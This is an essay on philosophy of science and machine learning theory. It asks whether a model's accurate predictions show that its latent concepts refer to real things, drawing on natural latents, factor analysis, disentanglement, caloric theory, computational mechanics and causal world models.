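Reports of ghosts recur too. People in one region might tell of ghosts in white who appear on staircases at night, while people in another tell of headless riders. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the reports from two neighbouring towns. A folklorist who doesn't believe in ghosts uses a latent for the local tradition. This latent is close to natural because either town's reports reveal the tradition, and once you know the tradition, one town's reports tell you little more about the other's.

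A believer who has listened to the same people as the folklorist has a latent for what the local ghosts are like. If she and the folklorist expect the same reports, and her latent also explains why the two towns agree, the theorem applies to them. Her value "they wear white" corresponds to his value "people here tell of ghosts in white", and each can work out the other's value with little or no error.

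The believer's concept tracks a real pattern. The pattern also passes Dennett's test, because the reports can be described more briefly by using the tradition than by listing each one. It does not follow that her concept refers to a spirit, and it may not refer to the tradition either. She thinks the ghosts wore white before anyone told a story about them and would still wear white if everyone forgot them. Neither belief could be true of a tradition. The theorem matches the values of the two latents over one set of variables, but it does not cover the agents' other beliefs about them.

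Dennett's remarks about astrology suggest that we can find out which pattern a concept tracks by checking which bets it helps someone win. He observes that astrology offers an elaborate system of patterns, but that nobody has ever got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others". Someone who knew astrology well could still win bets about what the next astrologer will say about people born in August. Similarly, a believer in ghosts could win bets about what the next witness will report, but she would have no advantage in betting on where a dead man hid his will, which his ghost ought to know. Her concept tracks a pattern in what people say about ghosts, and it doesn't help her with bets where a real spirit would make a difference.

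Whether a concept tracks recurring structure depends on which environment the structure is supposed to be in. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* makes a related point, that all latents are particular to an environment. It suggests that aliens who had just landed might lack our concepts even if these are natural on Earth, but would probably acquire some of the same natural latents after observing Earth with suitable senses. Language models have mostly observed text written by people, which according to the paper differs substantially from the environment people live in. Ghosts recur in text just as trees do, so a latent for ghosts that is close to natural over stories is not evidence that ghosts exist.

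### Shared mistakes and agreed variables

The theorem compares two models with each other, and it can apply even when both are wrong about the world. Suppose two regulars at a casino believe that a roulette wheel favours either red or black each evening, so that whichever colour comes up more often in the first half of the evening always does so in the second half too. One thinks the wheel has moods. The other suspects a hidden magnet, which the owner reverses on some days. Since they share the same expectations, the theorem applies, and each can translate the other's latent perfectly. But the wheel is fair, and the more frequent colour is the same in both halves only about half the time.

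In their model, "tonight's colour" is a natural latent that can be computed from either half of the evening. In the casino, the two computations often disagree, so the evening has no favoured colour. Two people can therefore understand each other completely when they use a term that refers to nothing. In this case they would soon notice the error if they kept a record, because it affects their predictions about the spins, but they couldn't detect it from the theorem alone.

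A less obvious assumption is that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same variables. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this one of their main criticisms in a 2023 review of Wentworth's work on abstraction. They considered two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the positions contain redundant information. Describing the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them would remove the redundancy.

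With numbers, the change is drastic. Suppose the centre of mass is at 10 or −10, and the first particle's position minus the second's is 2 or −2, with all four combinations equally likely. The possible pairs of positions are then

$$(11, 9), \quad (9, 11), \quad (-9, -11), \quad (-11, -9)$$

Each particle's position determines the other's, so the positions share two bits of information, and the whole arrangement is a natural latent over them. The centre of mass and the difference between the positions are independent, so they share no information, and the only natural latent over them is a constant. Both pairs of variables describe the same particles, and physicists use both kinds of description.

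Wentworth replied that the structure of our universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He argued, as he also does in the AXRP interview, that things interact directly only with what is near them, so the sensible variables are the states of small regions. A variable that mixed the states of five widely separated regions would be strange, and nothing in an agent's senses would mix them that way. One of the reviewers answered that the centre of mass of many particles is a perfectly reasonable variable, and that many small local changes of description can add up to one that involves everything.

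Wentworth's reply works well for trees. Two woods are separate places, and an alien would have to go out of its way to describe them by their sum and difference. The reply works less well for concepts such as marriage or a folk tradition, whose parts are spread across people and years. For these, someone has to decide which events belong together before asking what they have in common, and two agents might decide differently.

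Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that results about information ignore how an agent encodes it. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored his latent in a form scrambled by such a function, Alice's latent would still be a function of his, but nobody could carry out the translation. Wentworth agreed. The later theorem has the same limitation, since it guarantees that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who want to communicate must still do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents.

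The reviewers also objected that the results available in 2023 concerned what happens at infinite distance, whereas a gear's rotation matters only nearby. Wentworth accepted that this was a gap. The criticism is much weaker now, because the 2025 theorem needs only two variables and gives explicit bounds on the errors.

### Whether very different minds would converge

The theorem is about what agents could translate and doesn't show that they would form natural latents in the first place. Wentworth's broader claim, that they would, is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay opposing the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that there are fairly small summaries of the world that are useful for prediction and that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth adds that these are mostly the abstractions people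 use.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect convergence, though they describe the question as outside their main focus. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so agents would tend to use it when they predict some things from others and have limited room to carry information between them. It is also the largest redundant latent, which would suit an agent that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons apply to any agent with those constraints, whether human or alien.

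Wentworth points out that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, which is some evidence that concepts track recurring structure. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible million-bit pictures, and each way of sorting them into apples and other things is a possible meaning of the word. A learner who treated every sorting as equally plausible would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled pictures to find the right one. The baby must therefore already be choosing among very few candidate meanings, and Wentworth thinks natural abstractions explain where those candidates come from.

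This shows that children don't consider most of the possible meanings, but it is weaker evidence that the few they do consider come from the world. All babies have human brains, which might shape that short list as much as apples do. Children also seem to pick up the word "ghost" from a few stories. If so, learning a word quickly isn't a sign that it refers to anything.

Agents can also perform well without having similar internal structures. Wentworth concedes that an optimal strategy could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, so that everything in between looks like noise. He thinks any convergence must come from agents needing strategies that keep working when conditions change a little. He told an interviewer that his mathematics didn't yet address which agents the hypothesis covers. Wentworth and Lorell later cited signs that different neural networks learn similar internal representations,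 which would be evidence of convergence among systems that people have built.

An agent might also need less detail than the theorem assumes. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who contrasted an insect-eating bird that tracks individual insects with an anteater that averages over the area where the ants are. To the anteater, "ant" is something like "water", a substance there can be more or less of. If the anteater's latent doesn't account for all the dependence between two parts of the nest, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the anteater's model contains the bird's concept.

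*A Test Suite for Concepts*, written in 2026 by someone still learning the theory, complained that little had been done to apply the mathematics to ordinary concepts. It said that Wentworth and Lorell kept returning to ideal gases and dogs, occasionally used teacups and biased coins, and very rarely discussed anything like friendship, loyalty or beauty. It also said that they were too vague about how the mathematics applied to the examples they did use. *Natural Latents* gives some support to this last complaint. Its only example with calculated errors is the median of the coin tosses, and Wentworth and Lorell say that their discussion of gases and dice contains no formalism.

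The writer's remedy is to test each new piece of theory on a fixed list of concepts, including a particular ball called Bluey, dogs in general, monogamy and consciousness. Proposed additions included unicorns, magic and divinities. These would make the list much more useful for questions about reference, because testing a method only on concepts that refer to something can't show whether it would recognise one that doesn't.

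Another reader doubted that all agents would find the same concepts useful, since dogs reportedly sort objects more by size and texture, and less by shape, than people do. The writer agreed that agents with different experience, senses and goals would form different concepts, but hoped that some concepts are so useful that nearly all agents would acquire them. The writer considers this an empirical claim that researchers will eventually work out how to test. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, by the same writer, describes natural latents as hard to find because the requirements are so strict.

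Number fits the theory poorly, as a reader of the 2023 review pointed out. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three things, but examining any one of them doesn't show that there are three. The concept of three therefore isn't redundant over the objects, even though it is useful to almost any mind that counts.

Monogamy has a similar problem. Let $X_1$ be a couple's first ten years together and $X_2$ their next ten. An affair in the fifteenth year leaves no trace in $X_1$, so the first ten years don't determine whether the couple were monogamous for all twenty. A lasting disposition to be faithful would be closer to redundant, since it should show in both decades, but someone with that disposition can still have an affair. The natural latent, if there is one, would then differ from what the word means.

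## Why accurate prediction does not settle what a concept refers to

Two people can share a natural latent and both be wrong, as the regulars at the roulette table were. An obvious remedy is to require that their predictions also come true. This suggests a simple argument for reference:

1. The model predicts its observables accurately.
2. That would be a coincidence unless its latents corresponded to real things.
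3. So its latents probably correspond to real things.

The no-miracles argument in philosophy of science supports realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true and their terms mostly refer. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The argument is persuasive in everyday cases. If someone expects bark, shade and falling leaves ahead and finds all of them, it would be strange if there were no tree.

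A good fit to old data is easy to get, so it does not establish that a model predicts accurately. *Factor Models*, a textbook chapter by Shalizi (2016), describes an experiment in which a researcher fitted factor models to artificial data that no factor model had produced. The factors still "explained" 40 or 50 percent of the variance, and sometimes more, while the typical figure in published research was also about 50 percent. Shalizi recommends comparing models by their predictions of new data, and sees no good reason why factor analysts so rarely do this.

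Real predictive success can also mislead if few candidate models have latents that refer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates have such latents, and all 10 predict well. If only 5 percent of the other 990 also predict well, there are about 60 successful models, and only one in six has latents that refer. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender raised this problem in 2004. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the example doesn't refute the argument from predictive success to reference. But it shows that most successful models could have latents that don't refer, even if a model without referring latents is unlikely to predict well.

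### One ability or ten thousand bonds

The claim about coincidence is even weaker if a model with quite different latents would have made the same predictions. Psychologists have argued about a case like this for more than a century.

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that schoolchildren's marks in different subjects all correlate, and he proposed that one general ability, $g$, explains this. In this single-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on $g$, so three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

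Godfrey Thomson showed that such numbers could arise in another way. Imagine that a mind contains 10,000 small, independent elements, known as bonds, each of which varies in strength from person to person. Every test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is their sum. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap. If they use $n_i$ and $n_j$ bonds and share $n_{ij}$, and all bonds vary equally, the correlation is

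$$r_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

Suppose three tests sample 81, 64 and 49 percent of the bonds. The first two tests, with 8,100 and 6,400 bonds, will share 5,184 on average, which gives a correlation of 5,184/7,200, or 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.63 and 0.56 for the other pairs. In general, sampling a proportion $p$ of the bonds affects the correlations in the same way as a loading of $\sqrt{p}$ on a single factor.

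Three correlations are easy to match, so Spearman relied on a stricter condition that needs four tests:

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

A fourth test with a loading of 0.6 would correlate 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42 with the others, and all three products would be 0.3024. Spearman found that such products were roughly equal for the school marks he studied, and concluded that a general factor must exist. But a fourth test that samples 36 percent of the bonds gives the same correlations on average, and so the same products.

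Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to demonstrate the problem. He designed ten imaginary tests using 145 factors, none of which entered more than five of the tests. The correlations differed by an average of 0.016 from those of a design with a general factor. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice to produce scores for 36 imaginary boys, and the results passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson acknowledged that his arrangement wasn't random, so the experiment shows that Spearman's inference to a general factor can fail, but not how often it does.

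Shalizi instead simulated 50 people taking 11 tests that drew on random selections from 500 bonds, and repeated this 200 times. A standard statistical test of whether one factor was enough to explain the scores gave almost the same spread of results as it would if a single factor had produced them.

Tests can correlate as if they shared a general factor even when no bond enters all of them. In the example with three tests, about a quarter of the bonds enter all three. But if twenty tests each sample half of the 10,000 bonds, the chance that even one bond enters all twenty is about 1 in 100. Every pair of tests still correlates about 0.5, as if each test had a loading of 0.71 on one factor.

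A better reason for suspicion is that the total of all a person's bonds correlates, on average, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the original three tests, exactly as $g$ does, and accounts for the correlations between them. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model, examined closely, just restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. He adds that Thomson explicitly declined to claim that it accurately described how the mind works. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares modern versions of the two models, agrees that they are statistically indistinguishable but argues that they imply radically different accounts of the brain.

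Tredoux is right about the arithmetic, but the difference between a summary and a single cause matters for reference. If minds are as Thomson imagined, "$g$" is in the same position as "verbal ability". It refers to the total of a person's bonds if it means a summary, and to nothing if it means a single cause. Strengthening one bond would slightly raise the total but improve only the scores on tests that use that bond, whereas raising a single general ability would improve every score.

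The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell applies here too. Given enough tests, either half would yield nearly the same estimate of $g$, so $g$ would be close to a natural latent over the two halves. The full set of bonds also accounts for the dependence between the halves, so $g$ must be nearly a function of the bonds, namely their total. The theorem guarantees a translation from one model to the other, but it doesn't guarantee that a cause in one model is also a cause in the other.

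*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, suggests, only as an idea, that the geometry of the scores might distinguish the two models where correlations can't. The one-factor model requires people's expected scores to lie along a line, but the many-bonds model doesn't. If the bonds and the random errors are normally distributed, scores from a single sitting have the same distribution under both models, so the test would need more data, such as repeated sittings that average out the errors.

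Thomson concluded that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question", and he did not claim to have refuted Spearman.

### Rotating the latents

Larger sets of intelligence tests later violated Spearman's condition by more than chance could explain, so psychologists added factors. This improved the fit but made the factors harder to interpret.

Suppose vocabulary and spelling depend on verbal ability $V$, arithmetic and geometry depend on numerical ability $N$, and the two abilities are independent. One can replace them with two new latents:

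$$G = \frac{V + N}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad D = \frac{N - V}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$G$ looks like general ability, and $D$ looks like a leaning towards numbers over words. They are also independent if $V$ and $N$ are normally distributed with equal variance. The loadings change as follows:

| Test | Loading on $V$ | Loading on $N$ | Loading on $G$ | Loading on $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
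| Spelling | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both descriptions imply a correlation of 0.48 between vocabulary and spelling and zero between vocabulary and arithmetic. In the second description, the correlation with arithmetic is zero because the contributions from $G$ and $D$ cancel.

The replacement amounts to turning a pair of axes by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work as well. In matrix form, the model is $X = WF + e$, where $F$ lists the factors, $W$ their loadings and $e$ the independent errors. If the factors are independent and have variance 1, the covariances of the scores are

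$$\mathrm{Cov}(X) = WW^\top + \Psi$$

where $\Psi$ contains the variances of the errors. A rotation $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, the identity matrix. If we replace $F$ with $RF$ and $W$ with $WR^\top$, then $WW^\top$ becomes $WR^\top RW^\top$, which is $WW^\top$ again. The means and covariances determine a normal distribution completely, so every prediction about the scores stays the same. More pupils wouldn't help, because this is true of the exact distribution, not just of a sample.

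The descriptions still imply different causes. A course that raised only $V$ would help with vocabulary and spelling, while one that raised only $G$ would help with all four tests. Analysts often choose the rotation that brings many loadings close to zero because it is the easiest to interpret. That choice is reasonable if each ability affects only a few tests, but the quality of the fit is no evidence of that.

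Rotation doesn't change the number of factors, but Shalizi points out that means and covariances still don't reveal how many latents there are. Any linear model with $q$ factors has the same means and covariances as some model in which people belong to $q + 1$ distinct groups. Spearman's correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 could therefore come from two kinds of pupil, with no range of ability within either kind.

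In this case the full distribution of scores may help. If the two kinds of pupil were equally common and errors were normally distributed, scores on a test would have two peaks if its loading were above about 0.71, and one peak if it were lower.

### What unlimited data cannot separate

A model of pictures might contain latents for an object's colour and size. Researchers call a learned representation "disentangled" if changing only one of these factors changes only one of its components. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can find such a representation from the data alone for every possible data source.

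Their theorem concerns a model with two or more independent, continuous latents $z$. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but changing any one component of $z$ changes every component of $f(z)$. A second model can use $f(z)$ as its latents and generate a picture by first inverting $f$ and then proceeding as the original model does. The two models therefore give every picture the same probability, but a representation that is disentangled with respect to one model's latents must be entangled with respect to the other's.

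Suppose colour and size are independent and each is spread evenly from 0 to 1. We can convert each value to its position on a normal curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The two new latents are also independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, whereas rotating the original values directly would be detectable because it would turn the square of possible values into a diamond. A colour of 0.9 and a size of 0.5 become 1.28 and 0 on the normal curve, then 0.91 and 0.91 after the rotation, and finally 0.82 and 0.82. A colour and size of 0.5 each stay at 0.5, so changing only the colour changes both new latents.

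According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), infinite data would not remove the problem. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program sees the correct label for each example, and some methods do reach the right answer as the examples accumulate.

The theorem makes it uncertain which property a latent refers to, but it isn't evidence that the latent refers to nothing. Each entangled latent is a function of the object's colour and size, and someone who knows both latents can recover both properties. But an agent with these latents would have no single concept of colour.

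Natural latents don't remove this ambiguity by themselves. If the pair "colour and size" is a natural latent, so is any one-to-one recoding of the pair, including the entangled one. To separate the two properties, an agent would have to compare different parts of the picture, because colour, as with the bicycle, is redundant over small patches and size may not be.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of pictures whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without using the true factors. This is evidence that the theorem matters in practice, though only for the methods and fairly simple pictures they tried.

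They allow that the task may still be possible, because real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Identifiability results describe when this works. A model's latent variables are identifiable if the distribution of the observed variables determines them, apart from harmless differences such as their order.

Independent latents that are mixed linearly can be identified as long as they are not normally distributed. Two evenly spread latents fill a square, and its edges show the directions of the axes. Two normal latents of equal variance form a round cloud with no preferred direction. But if the mixing can be nonlinear, the latents generally cannot be identified, as the example with colour and size shows.

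In 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved that even nonlinear models can be identifiable if the learner also observes another variable, such as the time or a category label. The latents must be independent of each other given this variable, and their distributions must change enough as it varies. Other methods use pairs of pictures known to share some factors.

All these results rest on assumptions about how the world produces the data. Accurate prediction alone doesn't establish those assumptions, although some have checkable consequences. Identifiability also guarantees only that the answer is unique among models of a given form. In Spearman's model with one factor and three or more tests, the correlations determine the loadings up to a change of sign, because there is no second factor to rotate towards. This is true even if Thomson's bonds, rather than a single factor, produced the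 scores.

### A ghost that affects nothing

Even if only one model fitted the data, its success would belong to the model as a whole. Suppose a model predicts creaks $X$ from the temperature $T$ of the roof timbers. Now add a ghost whose mood $H$ has no arrows to or from anything else. The probability of the creaks becomes

$$\sum_{t,h} P(X \mid t)\,P(t)\,P(h) = \sum_t P(X \mid t)\,P(t)$$

because the probabilities of the ghost's possible moods add up to 1. The enlarged model predicts every creak exactly as well as before. If predictive success were evidence for each latent in a model, anyone could obtain evidence for a ghost by adding one to a good weather model.

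This ghost is easy to spot because nothing depends on it. Another ghost might take part in every prediction and still contribute nothing. Suppose it is angry on 90 percent of cold nights and 10 percent of warm ones, and the stairs creak with probability 0.8 if it is angry and 0.2 if it isn't. The probability of a creak on a cold night is then

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

and on a warm night it is 0.26. After hearing a creak on a cold night, the agent gives a probability of 0.97 to the ghost's being angry. Deleting the ghost without changing anything else would leave the agent unable to predict creaks. But a model that stored just the numbers 0.74 and 0.26, with an arrow straight from temperature to creaks, would predict them equally well.

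The test for an idle latent must therefore allow the rest of the model to adjust. But if the test allows any adjustment at all, it would remove every latent, even trees, because one can always sum over a latent's possible values and keep only the resulting probabilities of the observables. Doing so often makes the model far larger. If a single yes-or-no latent accounts for all the dependence among 20 yes-or-no observables, removing it can mean storing more than a million numbers instead of 41. Removing the angry ghost does not enlarge the model in this way, because the ghost stands between only one cause and one effect.

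Part of a latent can also contribute nothing to prediction. Johnson (2014) explains in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis* that a factor always contains something the test scores can't determine, even when the loadings are fixed. In the paper's example, four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A weighted sum of the scores supplies about 74 percent of the factor's variance, and the other 26 percent can come from any variable unrelated to the scores.

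Two versions of the factor can therefore fit the scores perfectly yet correlate only 0.48. People might be spread evenly around the average in one version, while a small group has an exceptional amount of the ability in the other. When the scores determine less than half of the factor's variance, two versions can even correlate negatively, so people who rank high on one tend to rank low on the other.

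The philosopher John Norton argues that we should treat such surplus structure as representing nothing. Johnson replies that we can't remove it from a factor. No weighted sum of the scores can be a common cause that leaves the tests otherwise uncorrelated, so anyone who wants to explain the correlations by such a cause must accept a factor with an undetermined part. That part is needed only for the explanation and adds nothing to the predictions, so someone who doubts that the tests have a common cause has no reason to accept it.

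### Caloric

Many chemists and physicists of the late eighteenth century thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, whose particles repelled each other and were attracted to ordinary matter. No such fluid exists, but the theory explained why bodies expand when heated and why heat spreads from hot things to cold ones. It also explained why melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer, since caloric could combine with the ice and become hidden.

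Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory to correct Isaac Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which was about 15 percent too low. Sound compresses air so quickly that heat has no time to escape, so the air warms and pushes back harder. Laplace's formula is

$$v = \sqrt{\gamma P / \rho}$$

where $P$ is the pressure of the air, $\rho$ is its density and $\gamma$ is the ratio of the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. Newton's formula lacks $\gamma$, which is about 1.4 for air. At 20 degrees Celsius, including it raises the answer from 290 to 343 metres per second, which is correct. People had already measured the speed of sound, so this wasn't a prediction of something unknown, but $\gamma$ can be measured separately and doesn't have to be adjusted to fit.

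*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), by the philosopher Larry Laudan, lists many theories that were successful in their time although their central terms referred to nothing. They include the theories of caloric, phlogiston and the ether, a medium that physicists thought carried light. If such theories were common, success would be poor evidence of reference. Laudan added that reference doesn't guarantee success either. Early theories of atoms and of drifting continents had little success for a long time, although atoms exist and continents do drift.

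Some theories on Laudan's list never predicted much, and realists can reasonably set those aside. Caloric is harder to dismiss. The usual reply is selective realism, which Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed in the 1990s. It holds that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. Laplace's calculation depends on the claims that rapid compression warms air and that no heat escapes in the time available. It doesn't need heat to be a fluid, so one can replace the fluid, like the angry ghost, without losing the prediction.

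Sadi Carnot's work on steam engines fits this reply less well. In 1824 he argued that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than a reversible one, which could equally run backwards. He compared caloric passing through an engine to water falling through a mill, with none of it used up. His conclusion is still standard physics, but the assumption that no heat is used up is false, because an engine turns some of it into work. Rudolf Clausius later reached the same conclusion without that assumption. A selective realist can say that Carnot needed only the weaker claim that an engine must pass heat from a hot body to a cold one. But that claim was much easier to separate from the rest of his argument once Clausius had shown how to do without caloric.

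The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects to this use of hindsight. Realists use today's physics to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two answers will tend to match whether or not success is a sign of truth. People who held the old theories often credited different parts. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations for electricity and magnetism remain in use, thought that light waves required a medium, the ether, to carry them. If he couldn't tell that his theory's success didn't depend on the ether, someone using a successful theory today may be unable to tell which parts its success doesn't depend on.

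Stanford's rejoinder is strong, but scientists weren't always so attached to the parts of their theories that failed. Antoine Lavoisier, who helped introduce the word "caloric", wrote in his 1789 textbook that heat was hard to understand without a real fluid. But he added that, strictly speaking, one need not suppose the fluid was real, and could treat caloric as whatever cause pushes the particles of matter apart. Lavoisier could see at the time that much of his chemistry didn't depend on what caloric was.

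An agent can run the same test on its own model by removing a latent and adjusting the rest. If the model predicts as well as before with no added complexity, the agent has good reason to think that the latent contributed nothing to its success. Failing to remove a latent is much weaker evidence that it refers, because the agent can test only the replacements it has thought of and may lack the right one, as Maxwell lacked a theory of waves without a medium.

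## What accurate prediction does establish

An agent that predicts well has learned something about the world, even if some of its concepts refer to nothing. Maxwell was wrong about the ether, for example, but his equations didn't succeed by luck. How much the agent must have learned depends on how good its predictions are and whether they stay good when someone interferes with the things it predicts.

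### Beating chance on new data

Suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s on a long tape. After a 0 it always prints a 1, and after a 1 it prints either symbol with equal chance. A 0 therefore follows half of the 1s and never follows another 0, so the tape has twice as many 1s as 0s.

Someone who knows only this proportion has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about each new symbol. Someone who also looks at the last symbol has no uncertainty after a 0 and one bit after a 1, which averages 0.67 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, use this kind of saving to define a pattern. A summary $R$ of the past captures a pattern if, for some number $L$ of observations still to come,

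$$H(\text{next } L \text{ observations} \mid R) < L \times H(\text{one observation})$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty of someone who treats the observations as independent of each other.

On this tape, using the last symbol improves the probabilities a person gives, but not their share of correct guesses. A person who always guesses 1 is right two-thirds of the time. A person who uses the last symbol is right every time after a 0 and half the time after a 1, which also comes to two-thirds. The two would still bet at different odds, because they give different probabilities.

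A large saving on new data is very unlikely to be luck. If the symbols were independent, the chance that a rival predictor would save $k$ bits or more would be at most $2^{-k}$, provided nobody adjusted the predictor after seeing the data. For 20 bits, that chance is less than one in a million, and a predictor that uses the last symbol saves about 20 bits in 80 symbols.

Predicting better than chance shows that the observables have some structure and that the model carries information about it. It shows much less about any one latent, since even the model with the angry ghost predicts better than chance.

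### What every perfect predictor keeps track of

Shalizi and Crutchfield also worked out what a predictor has to remember in order to do as well as possible. They put two pasts in the same causal state if both give the same probabilities for every future:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_1) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}_2)$$

On the tape only the last symbol matters, so there are two causal states, "after a 0" and "after a 1". An agent that remembers the last two symbols predicts equally well but has three states, since two 0s never occur in a row:

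| Last two symbols | How often | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Causal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | After a 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | After a 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | After a 0 |

The agent distinguishes "0, 1" from "1, 1", but the difference doesn't affect what the machine will print. The distinction takes up memory, because the agent's state contains 1.58 bits of information and the causal state only 0.92.

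Shalizi and Crutchfield's main result is that the state of any optimal predictor determines the causal state, except perhaps for pasts with zero probability. A predictor that used a single state for pasts from both causal states would have to give the same probabilities after all of them, and a mixture of different distributions is always more uncertain than those distributions are on average. Merging the tape's two causal states would raise the uncertainty about the next symbol from 0.67 bits to 0.92. The causal states are therefore the simplest optimal predictor, and any other optimal predictor with as little information in its states is the same predictor with its states relabelled.

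This resembles the guarantee for natural latents, but a causal state need not be a natural latent, because it can't always be inferred from future symbols. The future symbols on the tape provide only 0.25 of the causal state's 0.92 bits.

A concept that tracks a causal state has at least a modest referent, a property of the history of observables such as ending in a 1. But an optimal predictor may also need a state that refers to nothing in the process. Before the agent has seen any of the tape, it should give the next symbol a two-thirds chance of being 1, which matches neither causal state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes such states as transient. The predictor may pass through them while it works out which recurring state it is in, but it doesn't return to them. The agent's starting state reflects its own ignorance. If the agent mistook this state for a third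 condition of the machine, its concept would refer to nothing, but it would still predict perfectly.

The result also covers only perfect prediction of the whole future. An agent that predicts only the next few symbols can merge causal states whose futures differ only after those symbols, and a nearly optimal agent can merge states that are rare or barely different. The proofs assume that one knows the exact probability of every sequence, that observations and time are discrete, that the statistics never change, and that the agent predicts from the past of the series alone.

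*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the causal states and the transitions between them as a process's "effective theory". Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use "causal" in an extremely weak sense, taken from David Hume, in which a cause is just something that its effect regularly follows. An optimal predictor therefore hasn't necessarily discovered how the process works.

Two different machines could have produced the tape. One reads the last symbol on the tape. After a 0 it prints a 1, and after a 1 it tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1. The other machine never reads the tape. It tosses a coin repeatedly, printing "1" for heads and the two-symbol word "01" for tails. Each sequence of symbols has the same probability under both machines, so an observer could not tell from the tape whether the machine contains words.

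### When someone changes the tape

Now suppose someone paints a 0 over the latest symbol, whatever it was, before the machine prints the next one. The machine that reads the tape will certainly print a 1. The machine that prints words is unaffected, so the chance of a 1 stays at two-thirds. An agent betting on the next symbol now needs to know which machine is printing, although it didn't need this to predict the undisturbed tape perfectly.

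Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby shows only that some optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function may be trivial. A thermostat that always left the heating on would be such a regulator if that were the best policy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a successful agent must have a model of what it controls, although writers often cite it for that claim and the paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

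Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about an agent that sees some of the variables in a causal graph, possibly none, and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on other variables. Before the agent decides, someone may intervene on any of the variables, for example by fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a set amount, and may choose between interventions at random. The agent knows which intervention or random mixture of interventions is in force.

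The tape shows how the proof works. Suppose the agent can't see the tape and wins a prize of 1 if it correctly bets on the next symbol. With probability $q$, someone paints a 0 over the latest symbol. Otherwise they wait for the next symbol and paint a 0 over that. If $p$ is the chance that the machine prints a 1 after someone paints over the latest symbol, the expected advantage of betting on 1 is

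$$q(2p - 1) - (1 - q) = 2pq - 1$$

An optimal agent therefore switches from betting on 0 to betting on 1 when $q$ passes $1/(2p)$. The switch comes at 0.5 for the machine that reads the tape, where $p$ is 1, and at 0.75 for the machine that prints words, where $p$ is 2/3. An analyst who varies $q$ and watches the bets can work out $p$ without looking inside the agent.

By combining many such tests, Richens and Everitt show that the choices of an optimal agent determine the whole causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. If the agent's expected utility may fall short of the best possible by up to $\delta$, one can recover approximate probabilities $P'$ that satisfy

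$$|P'(X_i \mid \text{direct causes}) - P(X_i \mid \text{direct causes})| \leq \gamma(\delta)$$

The error $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. In the betting example, a $\delta$ of 0.05 would let the agent switch up to 5 percent too early or too late, which is still accurate enough to tell the two machines apart. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate enough causal model can do nearly as well as possible under these interventions.

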